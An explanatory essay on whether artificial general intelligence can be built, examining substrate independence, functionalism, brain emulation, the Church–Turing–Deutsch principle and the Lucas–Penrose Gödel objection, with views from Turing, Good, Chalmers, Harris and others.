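# Can artificial general intelligence be built? The argument from substrate independence and continued progress

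## The argument and its four premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that does the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, from learning a language to proving a theorem or running a business. Writers set the threshold differently, and some think existing systems have already passed it. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the ablest people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies state AGI as their goal, and many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that someone will build it. Muehlhauser (2012), for instance, based a survey of those dangers on three claims. The first, which the others depended on, was that people have a substantial chance of creating human-level AI before 2100, and the last was about destruction.

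The reasons for expecting such machines come down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. Its abilities do not depend on its biological material.
3. Progress in building intelligent machines will continue to human level.
4. Human ability is not the upper limit.

Therefore people will build machines as capable as themselves, and after that machines more capable.

If the brain is a physical system, then thinking is a physical process that follows the same laws as all other matter. The brain is then an existence proof that at least one arrangement of atoms can have general intelligence. If thought depends on something non-physical, the brain doesn't prove this. A machine might still achieve general intelligence without the non-physical ingredient, as a calculator does arithmetic without it, but the brain would not be evidence that it could. If the ingredient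 contributes to general intelligence and no one can manufacture it, AGI may be impossible.

The second premise is usually called substrate independence, the claim that an ability depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. The psychologist Steven Pinker combines it with the first premise when he writes that knowledge, reason and purpose need neither an immaterial soul nor "miraculous powers of neural tissue". Someone can reject the soul and still think that the material matters. On that view, the brain is a machine and engineers may hope to build another, but they will need the right material, perhaps living cells, and better software on silicon chips will not be enough.

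Premise 3 combines the claims that human-level AI is within reach and that people will keep working until they achieve it. If either is false, AGI is possible only in principle. Progress could continue forever and still fall short if the gains shrink quickly enough, just as a runner who covers half a mile, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on never finishes the mile.

If human ability is the upper limit, progress would stop at machines as good as the best people. Those machines could still be fast and numerous, so some worries depend less on the fourth premise than others do.

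### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician Alan Turing had most of the pieces of this argument by 1951. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed that instead of asking "Can machines think?" we ask whether a machine could pass for a person when an interrogator questions it by typed messages. He considered it a superficial similarity that brains and computers both use electricity, since Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century that was to run on wheels and cards. He also hoped that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he spent most of the paper answering objections. A year later, he suggested that machines might surpass human ability. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as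 saying that a machine that thinks "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?"

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for that worry in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's claim is stronger than premise 4, which requires only that human ability is not the upper limit. Premise 4 could be true without an explosion if each further gain turned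 out to be slow and expensive.

Philosophers now discuss the argument in the form David Chalmers gave it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. These premises describe successive stages, whereas the four premises above are reasons to think the stages can be reached. The first three support the arrival of AI, and the later stages need the fourth. Chalmers himself argues from brain emulation and from evolution that there will be AI.

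Most people who know the argument know it from *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk that the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave at a TED conference in June 2016. The talk has since had more than six million views on TED's website. Harris challenged anyone who doubted that superintelligence was possible to find a mistake in one of three assumptions: that "intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems", that "we will continue to improve our intelligent machines", and that "we don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it, likely".

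His first assumption combines premises 1 and 2, which hides the view that the brain is physical and its material matters. By the end of the talk, Harris makes a stronger claim, asking his audience to admit that the basis of intelligence is "some appropriate computational system". This is computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation. A physicist might accept that brains process information without accepting computationalism. His second assumption has the same problem as the runner. Harris holds that the rate of progress does not matter because "any progress is enough", but that is true only if the steps do not shrink too fast.

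His fallback argument on the upper limit does not depend on machines being smarter than people. Electronic circuits, he says, run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right (a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years). The underlying assumption is less secure, since fast circuits do not produce fast thought if the machine needs a great many operations to do what one nerve cell does. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

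### Four strengths of conclusion

"AGI can be built" may mean that it is possible in principle, that it is feasible in practice, that people will build it, or that they will build it soon. These claims need different support, and much of the disagreement about AGI is between people defending one claim and people attacking another.

Turing asked about possibility in principle, "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. Answering yes requires the premises that the brain is physical and that its abilities do not depend on its material, but none about progress, money or motive. If the machine need not be a digital computer, the second premise is unnecessary too. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers replies that, if so, a machine could be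 built that uses those processes too.

Building AGI is feasible in practice if people could obtain the necessary resources and knowledge. Turing put the storage capacity of the brain at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, guessed that 10^9 would be enough for the imitation game, and noted that the parts of his machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working at his rate for fifty years would produce roughly the required billion, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His estimate was far too optimistic about programming by hand, and he said himself that some quicker method seemed desirable, but the form of the argument is right. It goes beyond the first two premises by supporting the half of premise 3 that says human-level intelligence is within reach, though it does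 not show that anyone will fund the work.

The claim that people will build AGI also requires that progress continue. Harris thinks that only an event bad enough to destroy civilisation could stop it for good, and that there is "no brake to pull". Chalmers is more careful and qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His conclusion could therefore be true even if governments banned the research and AGI never arrived, whereas Harris's would be false.

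None of the four premises gives a rate of progress, so they cannot establish that artificial general intelligence will come soon. Chalmers read "before long" as "within centuries", with decades for each later step. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) concluded that, on this timetable, superintelligence will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Chalmers also collects bolder predictions: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky a singularity (an intelligence explosion and its consequences) by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates passed without these predictions coming true, though Yudkowsky had disowned his by then. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010,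 but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

A missed date for AGI refutes the claim that it would arrive by then, but not the claim that it is possible. It somewhat weakens the claims in between, such as that people will eventually build AGI, because people who misjudge how much work remains may also misjudge whether they can finish it. Not every argument about risk needs the strongest of these claims. People prepare for floods that probably won't come this year, and a substantial chance of AGI within a few decades would likewise be reason enough to think about it now.

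All four conclusions concern AGI, and none of them needs premise 4. The same four claims about superintelligence do.

### Intelligence as performance

To call a machine's intelligence human-level, one must be able to compare minds and machines. Chalmers's paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++ by comparison with people. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had given a talk on the argument without defining these terms. For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs, and by dispositions to behave. He also assumes, for simplicity, that a single measure ranks all systems, and he grants that a critic might reject this assumption.

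This definition suits an argument about risk because the harm comes from a system's outputs. If a program finds a way into a bank's computers, the bank loses its money whether or not the program understood, in some deeper sense, what a bank is. Chalmers makes the general point that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". The definition also sets aside, by stipulation, the best-known philosophical objection, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and have no mind. That objection is compatible with the conclusion, so anybody who wants to go from "the machine performs as well as a person" to "the machine has a mind" must argue for that separately.

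Consciousness, meaning the capacity for subjective experience, is the main thing left out. It differs from intelligence, since a mouse may well feel pain but cannot do algebra. Turing thought consciousness held real mysteries but that his question could be answered without solving them. Harris compares the danger to the way people treat ants, which they don't hate but will exterminate to put up a building, and says machines might treat people the same way "whether they're conscious or not". Consciousness matters a great deal for how people ought to treat machines, but it has no bearing on whether AGI is possible unless some human ability depends on it, so that no unconscious machine could match that ability.

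### Training, compute and benchmarks

Nearly all the systems whose performance people now argue about come from machine learning, which means building a program by adjusting its parameters to fit data or feedback instead of writing its rules by hand. The program is usually a neural network, which takes in numbers that may represent words or pixels and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and passes a simple function of the total to the next layer. The weights are the parameters, and a large network has billions of them. They start out random, so the network's output is useless at first.

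A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next word of a text. Suppose the text begins "The capital of France is". The network returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary and gives "Paris" 0.20. The training program measures the error, or loss, as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for every weight, how a tiny change in that weight would alter the loss, and it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

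new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

If "Paris" now gets 0.25, the loss has fallen to about 1.39. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. In a later stage, people or automatic checkers reward good answers, and training makes such answers more probable.

Turing anticipated much of this. His quicker method was to program something like a child's mind and teach it, partly by signals of reward and punishment. He expected the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

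Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A standard network uses every weight to process every word, so training compute grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of words, and doubling both quadruples the compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models, such as five hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. The score reflects only a sample of the model's performance and can mislead, because the problems may have leaked into the training data or the tasks that are easy to mark may not be the ones that matter. Chalmers's definition covers what a system would do across all sorts of situations, so a high score on one benchmark is evidence of general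 intelligence but not proof.

Critics of the argument rarely reject all four premises. Penrose, for example, accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism but denies that a computer could do what the brain does.

| Premise | Who denies it | Form of the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The brain is a physical system | Dualists, who hold that the mind is partly non-physical | Something non-physical helps to produce thought, and engineers may be unable to reproduce it |
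| 2. Its abilities do not depend on its material | Philosophers and scientists who tie the mind to living tissue, or to physical processes that no computer can reproduce | A digital computer can at best imitate some of what a brain does |
| 3. Progress continues to human level | Complexity theorists, some machine-learning researchers, and people who expect shortages, disasters or bans | The problem is too hard to solve with any obtainable resources, present methods lack something essential, or the work stops first |
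| 4. Human ability is not the upper limit | People who doubt that intelligence is one scale, or who expect diminishing returns | "Above human" has no clear meaning, or the gains beyond human level are small |

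## The case that intelligence does not depend on its material

The usual support for the second premise is functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state tends to follow bodily damage and makes a creature wince, avoid the cause and want relief. Similarly, any device that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm is a thermostat, whether it contains a bending metal strip or an electronic sensor. If minds are like this, a machine has a mind when its parts fill the right roles, and the material of those parts matters only so far as it affects how well they fill them.

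### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave functionalism its best-known argument in the 1960s. He was arguing against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, as water is H2O. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, reconstruct the argument before criticising it. If pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, nothing can feel pain without being in that state. But mammals and molluscs have very different brains, and Putnam thought that both could feel pain, so he concluded that pain cannot be that brain state.

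The argument depends on multiple realizability, the claim that the same mental state or ability can occur in more than one kind of physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists the brains of animals on Earth, properly programmed digital computers, and the green slime of imagined extraterrestrials as candidates for pain. Only the animals are actual cases, and the argument is supposed to settle, among other things, whether a computer could be in pain or do whatever else a mind does.

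Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and he used Turing's theory of computing machines to explain this. A probabilistic automaton has a set of internal states and a table that gives the probability of every possible next state and output for each state and input. If someone pricks a creature in state A with a pin, the table might give a probability of 0.9 that the creature flinches and moves to state B, and 0.1 that it does not react and stays in A. In state B, the same pin might make it cry out. With enough states, such a table could describe everything the creature is disposed to do without mentioning nerve cells. Putnam allowed that even an immaterial soul could follow such a table, so his theory does not assume that the brain is physical.

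This is a computational version of functionalism, and other versions give less support to the idea that machines could have minds. Some philosophers define a mental state by what evolution selected it to do. Polger and Shapiro point out that a full account of pain of this kind would include a good deal about the bodies in which pain evolved. They think multiple realizability has its best chance under the computational version, because that version specifies the least about the material.

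### Mousetraps and adding machines

A corkscrew can be made of steel or aluminium and can use one lever or two, but it must be rigid and able to grip to pull a cork. Mousetraps can use springs or glue, but they all have to hold a mouse. Both are therefore multiply realizable, though each one's function requires a particular sort of physical object, which limits the materials it can be made from.

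An adding machine can be made from a wider range of materials than a mousetrap. The numerals it works on can be beads, holes in a card, voltages or pencil marks. It needs only enough distinguishable states, and some way for those states to change one another in the right pattern. Philosophers call this medium independence. It is stronger than multiple realizability because the inputs and outputs, as well as the mechanism between them, can take different physical forms. If thinking is like adding, any medium with a rich enough structure will do in principle. A machine may still be able to think if thinking is more like trapping mice, but engineers will first have to find out which physical properties it requires.

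John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He was writing about formal systems, in which rules govern the movement of tokens, as in chess. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, recounts Haugeland's example of a chess game between two penthouses, with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and sixty-four rooftops as squares. This would still be chess. Football is different, because changing the length of the pitch changes the game. Haugeland took computers to be automatic formal systems, and he suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might be two media for equivalent ones. If so, a computer's mind would be genuine, just as the helicopter game is genuine chess. He qualified the suggestion with a "maybe", and he did not think that just anything could serve as a medium. In 1997 he added that the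 medium "has to support whatever structure or form is necessary".

Gualtiero Piccinini, who supplied the contrast with mice and corks, built a theory of computing on medium independence. On his account, a physical system computes if its function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. The vehicles are the variables that the system processes, such as voltage levels, and the rule maps inputs (with the system's internal states, if they matter) to outputs. The theory is meant to distinguish laptops and perhaps brains from dinner plates and tomatoes, which obey mathematical laws but do not compute. In his early work, as he recalls in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, he counted only operations on strings of digits as computing, which made analog computers hard to account for. The broader definition, which includes them, is adapted from the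 philosopher Justin Garson. Garson had drawn on the physiologist Edgar Adrian's finding in the 1920s that nerve impulses carry information on the same principles in many species and sense organs.

Piccinini's case that the brain computes also starts from that finding. Light strikes the eye and pressure waves strike the ear, but the nerves carry both signals as trains of similar impulses. The brain's processing seems to depend on the frequency and timing of these impulses, which are properties that many physical systems can have.

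*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes a common view among philosophers that all computation is medium-independent and that, if the brain computes, its computations must therefore be medium-independent too. The standard contrast is digestion, which consists of particular chemicals acting on food. A computer can add by simulating an adding machine, but it cannot digest food by simulating a stomach.

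### One sum in three materials

Take 6 + 3 in binary notation, where 6 is 110 and 3 is 011. The method goes column by column from the right. If *a* and *b* are the two digits in a column and *c* is the carry from the column before, then

*a* + *b* + *c* = 2 × (new carry) + (digit of the answer)

In the ones column, 0 + 1 gives 1 with nothing to carry. In the twos column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry of 1. In the fours column, 1 + 0 plus the carry gives 0 and another carry, which becomes the 1 in the eights column. The answer is 1001, or 9.

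A person can add in binary on an abacus if each rod stands for a power of two and a raised bead stands for 1. The user looks at the digits in a column, sets the bead for the answer, remembers the carry and moves left. The user applies the rule, so the abacus and its user do the addition together.

A relay is a switch that closes when current flows through an electromagnet beside it. The carry should be 1 when at least two of the three digits are 1, so an engineer wires up three pairs of switches, one for each pair of digits. The switches in each pair are wired in series, so current passes only if both close. The three pairs are wired in parallel, so current through any one of them gives a carry. An engineer can build much the same circuit from transistors, which have no moving parts, because a voltage at one terminal of a transistor controls whether current flows between the other two.

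| | Abacus and user | Relays | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands for 1 | A raised bead | Current in a wire | A high voltage |
| What produces the carry | The user, who knows the rule | Magnetic switches | Electronic switches |
| Rough time for one column | A second or more | Thousandths of a second | Less than a billionth of a second |
| Answer to 6 + 3 | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |

All three devices give the same output for every pair of inputs and go through the same digits and carries to get there. They differ enormously in speed, size and energy use.

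Two systems can also produce the same output from the same input by different steps. On an ordinary decimal abacus, the user adds three to six on the ones rod without carrying. For most purposes, a person who wants the sum won't care which method produced it. But speed matters when a task has a deadline. A material that can carry out every step still fails at the task if the answer comes too late, as when an abacus finishes tomorrow's weather forecast next year. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* builds a case against machine intelligence on this sort of practical limit.

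### Evidence from networks and animals

Discoveries about the visual cortex of cats inspired the convolutional network, in which one small set of weights scans every part of an image for a pattern such as an edge. These networks became good at recognising objects, and neuroscientists then asked whether their inner workings also resemble the brain's. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, and record the activity of the network's units and the animal's nerve cells. They fit a weighted sum of the units' activity to each cell's firing on some of the images, then use that sum to predict the cell's firing on the remaining images.

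Yamins, Hong and colleagues made this comparison with monkeys in *Performance-Optimized Hierarchical Models Predict Neural Responses in Higher Visual Cortex* (2014). They chose networks for how well they sorted objects into categories, not for likeness to a brain. The top layer of the best network still predicted the responses of cells in a late stage of the monkeys' visual system better than earlier models had, and its middle layers predicted the responses of cells in the stage before. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared dozens of language models with recordings of people's brain activity in *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021). The best models predicted responses to sentences about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better.

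The language result now looks weaker. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and the earlier method allowed neighbouring sentences to be divided between the fitting data and the test data. With that split, a trivial predictor based only on closeness in time did better than the language models.

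Piccinini and Neal Anderson think that the similarities between biological and artificial networks illustrate the medium independence of neural computation. But a good prediction shows only that two systems vary together over the range tested, and their internal steps may differ. A quartz clock, for example, predicts the position of a pendulum clock's hands almost perfectly, though it has no pendulum. Chirimuuta adds that artificial networks reproduce only some of the abilities of the brain areas they model and learn at very different rates from animals. She also acknowledges a study that supports the other side, in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She considers it an open question in neuroscience how much detail matters.

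These networks recognise objects and run on silicon, which may be the most useful fact about them for the second premise. An ability once found only in creatures with nerve cells now occurs without them, whether or not the networks do it the way monkeys do.

Animals are weaker evidence than they first appear, because their brains differ in layout but not in material. Crows make tools, though birds lack the neocortex, the six-layered sheet of tissue that mammals rely on for reasoning. Octopuses learn to open jars, and most of their nerve cells are in their arms. So brains with quite different layouts can support similar abilities, but crows and octopuses still think with living nerve cells, as people do. Even the layouts may differ less than anatomists used to believe. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A Cortex-Like Canonical Circuit in the Avian Forebrain*, traced nerve fibres in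 pigeons and barn owls and found a grid that resembles the wiring of the mammalian cortex.

### Polger and Shapiro's objection

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is common even among animals. In their book on the question (Polger and Shapiro 2016), they want a stricter test than mere physical difference. According to *The Multiple Realization Book*, a review of that work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the issue is whether two brains that share a mental state differ as a waiter's corkscrew differs from a double-lever one, or only as a steel corkscrew differs from an aluminium one. The difference in levers counts because it changes how the corkscrew pulls the cork, which a change of metal does not.

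Octopuses fail the test for another reason. Their brains do different things from human brains as well as being built differently, so they are not a case of the same psychology in a different body. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related complaint in 1999, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits them with starting the criticism that many supposed examples fail under scrutiny. They argued that people describe the mental state coarsely, as "pain", but the brain finely, cell by cell, and so conclude that the same state occurs in many different brains. If we describe both coarsely, the brains also have a lot in common, and if we describe both finely, an octopus's pain is no longer quite the same state as a person's.

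*The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts Polger and Shapiro's criterion for multiple realization but argues that multiple realization is more common in the living world than they suggest. It combines their criterion with an account of how the parts of a system make up the whole, and applies the result to three examples.

Even if Polger and Shapiro are right about the animals, their test excludes the sort of case that matters most here. Suppose that engineers copied the organisation of a brain into some other material and that the copy worked in the same way. Like the aluminium corkscrew, the copy would not count as multiple realization by their strict standard, yet it would be about as clear an instance of substrate independence as anyone could ask for. Their objection does remove one piece of evidence, since the variety of animal minds can no longer be used to show that minds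 do not depend much on what they run on.

Their 2023 paper disputes the link between computing and multiple realizability. They argue that thinking does not count as computing merely because it resembles computing or because scientists can model it on a computer. Digestion also takes an input (undigested food) and returns an output (digested food), and no one concludes that stomachs are computers. Neuroscientists often use "computation" loosely, to mean whatever internal processes explain behaviour. Even if the brain does compute in some looser sense, they argue, it does not follow that its computations could run on anything else.

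### Whether the brain runs a formal system

Chirimuuta makes a similar argument against Haugeland. A description can be abstract in two ways. It can describe a mathematical object, such as the rules of chess, which have no weight or location. Or it can describe a physical object and leave things out, as a railway map leaves out hills. Williams distinguishes two senses of "medium independence" along these lines and warns that people confuse them. A model of the brain that ignores its chemistry is abstract only in the way the map is. Engineers designed digital computers to carry out formal systems, so for a computer the two kinds of description coincide. The brain was not designed to carry out a formal system, and the success of a simplified model does not show that it carries one out.

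In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, the philosopher Kirchhoff accepts that ordinary computers compute but holds that there is no evidence that nervous systems do. Corey Maley holds that some computing depends on its physical medium. In a differential analyser, an old type of analog computer, the rotation and displacement of the parts represent the quantities in an equation, so a description that omits these physical properties omits the computation.

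Maley's example has a fairly simple answer. Chirimuuta, who agrees with him about analog computers, notes that the machine would work as before if a rigid plastic disc replaced the metal one. The disc has to be rigid, as the screw of a corkscrew does, but it can be made of more than one material.

Zoe Drayson answered the neuroscientific critics in *Defending the Medium-Independence of Computation* (2025). As Chirimuuta reports her argument, the critics misunderstood the claim. Electrical conductivity and other properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, just as the physical properties of any computer affect its processing. But to compute is to implement a formal system, and a formal system has no physical properties to depend on, so computation in neural tissue is as medium-independent as computation in electronics. Drayson seems right about this, but her argument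 makes medium independence true of computation by definition, and so leaves open whether thinking is computation. Chirimuuta replies by asking for evidence that the brain implements any formal system at all.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that a system implements a computation when its causes and effects line up with those of the computation, which may give us a way to test for it. In the adding machine, for example, if someone blocks the carry from the twos column to the fours column during the sum 6 + 3, the written method gives 101, which is 5. A relay machine that really uses the method should also give 5 when a finger holds the corresponding switch open, while a device that had memorised the answers might still give 9. Researchers can intervene on the units of an artificial network in this way, but doing so in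 a living brain is far harder for an ability as complicated as following a conversation. For now, the question of what the brain computes remains mostly unanswered.

### How little the premise needs

Medium independence is a claim about every medium with enough structure, but Premise 2 requires only one medium other than the brain. The premise is true if silicon can support performance equal to a person's, even if clockwork cannot. It would also be true if the only alternative were a material no one has tried yet, but then it would give little reason to think AGI can be built with today's chips.

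Premise 2 is also about performance, whereas Putnam was arguing about what pain is. So a person can accept premise 2 even if they reject functionalism, which Polger and Shapiro's arguments give some reason to do, or agree with Kirchhoff that there is no evidence that brains compute.

Another reason to expect other materials to work does not rely on any theory of the mind. Most cognitive tasks, unlike digestion, have products that do not depend on their medium. A proof is the same in chalk or on a screen, and a translation or a plan for a bridge can be sent by post or by radio. For these tasks, the material can matter only in the process that leads from the question to the answer. For the premise to fail there, some step would have to rely on a property that only living tissue has, and every other route to an equally good answer would have to fail.

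Critics can more plausibly argue that AGI in a material other than brain tissue would take too much time or energy to be practical. An engineer could not use a method that took a thousand years or the output of a continent's power stations. The functionalist arguments don't address this objection, because they leave out physical differences such as the speed and energy use of an abacus and a transistor circuit. They make AGI in another material look possible in principle, and working machines show that some abilities, including arithmetic and object recognition, are also feasible in other materials.

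## The case from the brain and from evolution

An engineer who could copy a working brain closely enough would not need to know whether thinking is computation, or which theory of the mind is right. The copy would reproduce whatever matters for thinking, much as a photocopier reproduces a page in a language its owner can't read. Chalmers rests his main argument for human-level AI on this idea. He defines emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately, and argues as follows.

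1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using the capacity.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and affect each other in lawful ways. Every organ besides the brain seems to fit this description, and he finds nothing in biology or physics that makes the brain an exception. Some dualists can agree, because the brain is still a machine if consciousness is non-physical but never affects what nerve cells do. Dualists who think, like Descartes, that a non-physical mind helps to steer the body must disagree, because on their view a simulation of the nerve cells would lack something that shapes what people say and do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness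 but sees little evidence for this one. He adds that people might be able to emulate even a non-physical influence on behaviour, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect that people will be able to emulate a brain. The first, from physics, is that a computer can simulate microscopic processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating all the microscopic processes in a machine emulates the machine. The second is that neuroscientists have learned more about biological machines and become better at simulating them, with no apparent limit. The argument from physics shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. The case that it is feasible depends on progress in neuroscience, for which he allows centuries.

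An emulation would count as AI almost by definition, because it would reproduce the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour, and Chalmers defines intelligence only in terms of behaviour. John Searle's and Ned Block's objection that an emulation might have no mind therefore does not apply. However, an emulation would be only about as clever as the person it copied, so the argument gives little support to premise 4.

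### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that one simple kind of machine can compute everything that people would naturally regard as computable. Turing's machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory could compute the same functions. The conjecture is about mathematical procedures, but a brain is a physical object, so Chalmers needs a claim about physics.

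Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed what is now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In his strong version, a universal computer that operates by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. A simulation is perfect if preparing the computer and the system in corresponding ways, and making corresponding measurements on them, gives results with identical statistics. A computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

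Deutsch showed that Turing's machine does not meet this standard in classical physics. A billiard ball can be at any point along a continuous line. The finite inputs that fit on a tape can be put in an endless numbered list, but no such list includes every point on a line. A Turing machine can therefore only approximate the ball.

He then described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, which means roughly a system with a finite number of distinguishable states. A brain probably qualifies. According to the thermodynamics of black holes, the number of distinguishable states inside a closed surface of area *A* is at most

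*N* = exp(*Ac*³ / 4*ħG*)

where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere the size of a head the exponent is about 10^68, which is absurdly large but finite.

Deutsch showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, but he did not prove that nature obeys it. He wrote that this question must stay open until physicists better understand the state space and dynamics of the universe. He treats the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy, so a well-tested theory could contradict it. The bare postulates of quantum theory allow a system to evolve by a rule that no computer could calculate, although nobody has found one that does. His proof also establishes only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could obtain a brain's equations and starting state or wait long enough for the program to finish.

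Chalmers needs much less than a perfect simulation, however. Nerve cells are noisy, and a person who answers the same question twice does not produce the same pattern of impulses each time. A simulation whose errors are smaller than this noise should behave like the person in the sense Chalmers requires. In principle, he does not need a quantum computer either, because Deutsch's quantum computer computes no function of whole numbers that Turing's machine cannot. An ordinary computer could calculate the statistics of everything the quantum one does, though it might take vastly longer. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky rejects even this approximate version. According to the summary of his commentary on Chalmers in *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), he denies that a computer can simulate microscopic processes arbitrarily closely.

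### The objection from Gödel's theorem

The most famous argument that no computer can match a human mind comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can apply such rules mechanically. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

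The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in a paper read in 1959 and published in 1961. Suppose that some machine is equivalent to his mind. The arithmetic that the machine can prove forms a system F, and F cannot prove G(F). Lucas can see that G(F) is true, so he can do something the machine can't, and his mind is not equivalent to that machine. The same reasoning applies to any machine proposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if the argument works, it is impossible even in principle to build a computer with the same cognitive abilities as people.

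Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's version, which makes the assumption about self-knowledge explicit. Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures all his reasoning. He knows that he is sound, meaning that he never proves anything false, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that he is F. He therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although it should be able to establish whatever he can if F captures all his reasoning. He concludes that no formal system does.

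The weak point is the claim to know that the system F is consistent or sound. Gödel's reasoning shows Lucas only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. Lucas can do more than the machine only if he also knows that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but a formal system that matched a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and no one could tell by looking at it that it would never contradict itself. People contradict themselves often enough that the system might well be inconsistent. And if Lucas merely feels sure of his own consistency, a machine could be built to be just as sure of its own.

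Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, refutes Lucas's argument with general theorems implying that the arithmetic it requires is inconsistent. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, in the same journal issue, dismisses the argument as "a thoroughly dead horse". Krajewski agrees with Gödel and other leading logicians that Gödel's theorems alone do not show the mind to be non-mechanical. Gödel concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve, but he could not prove which.

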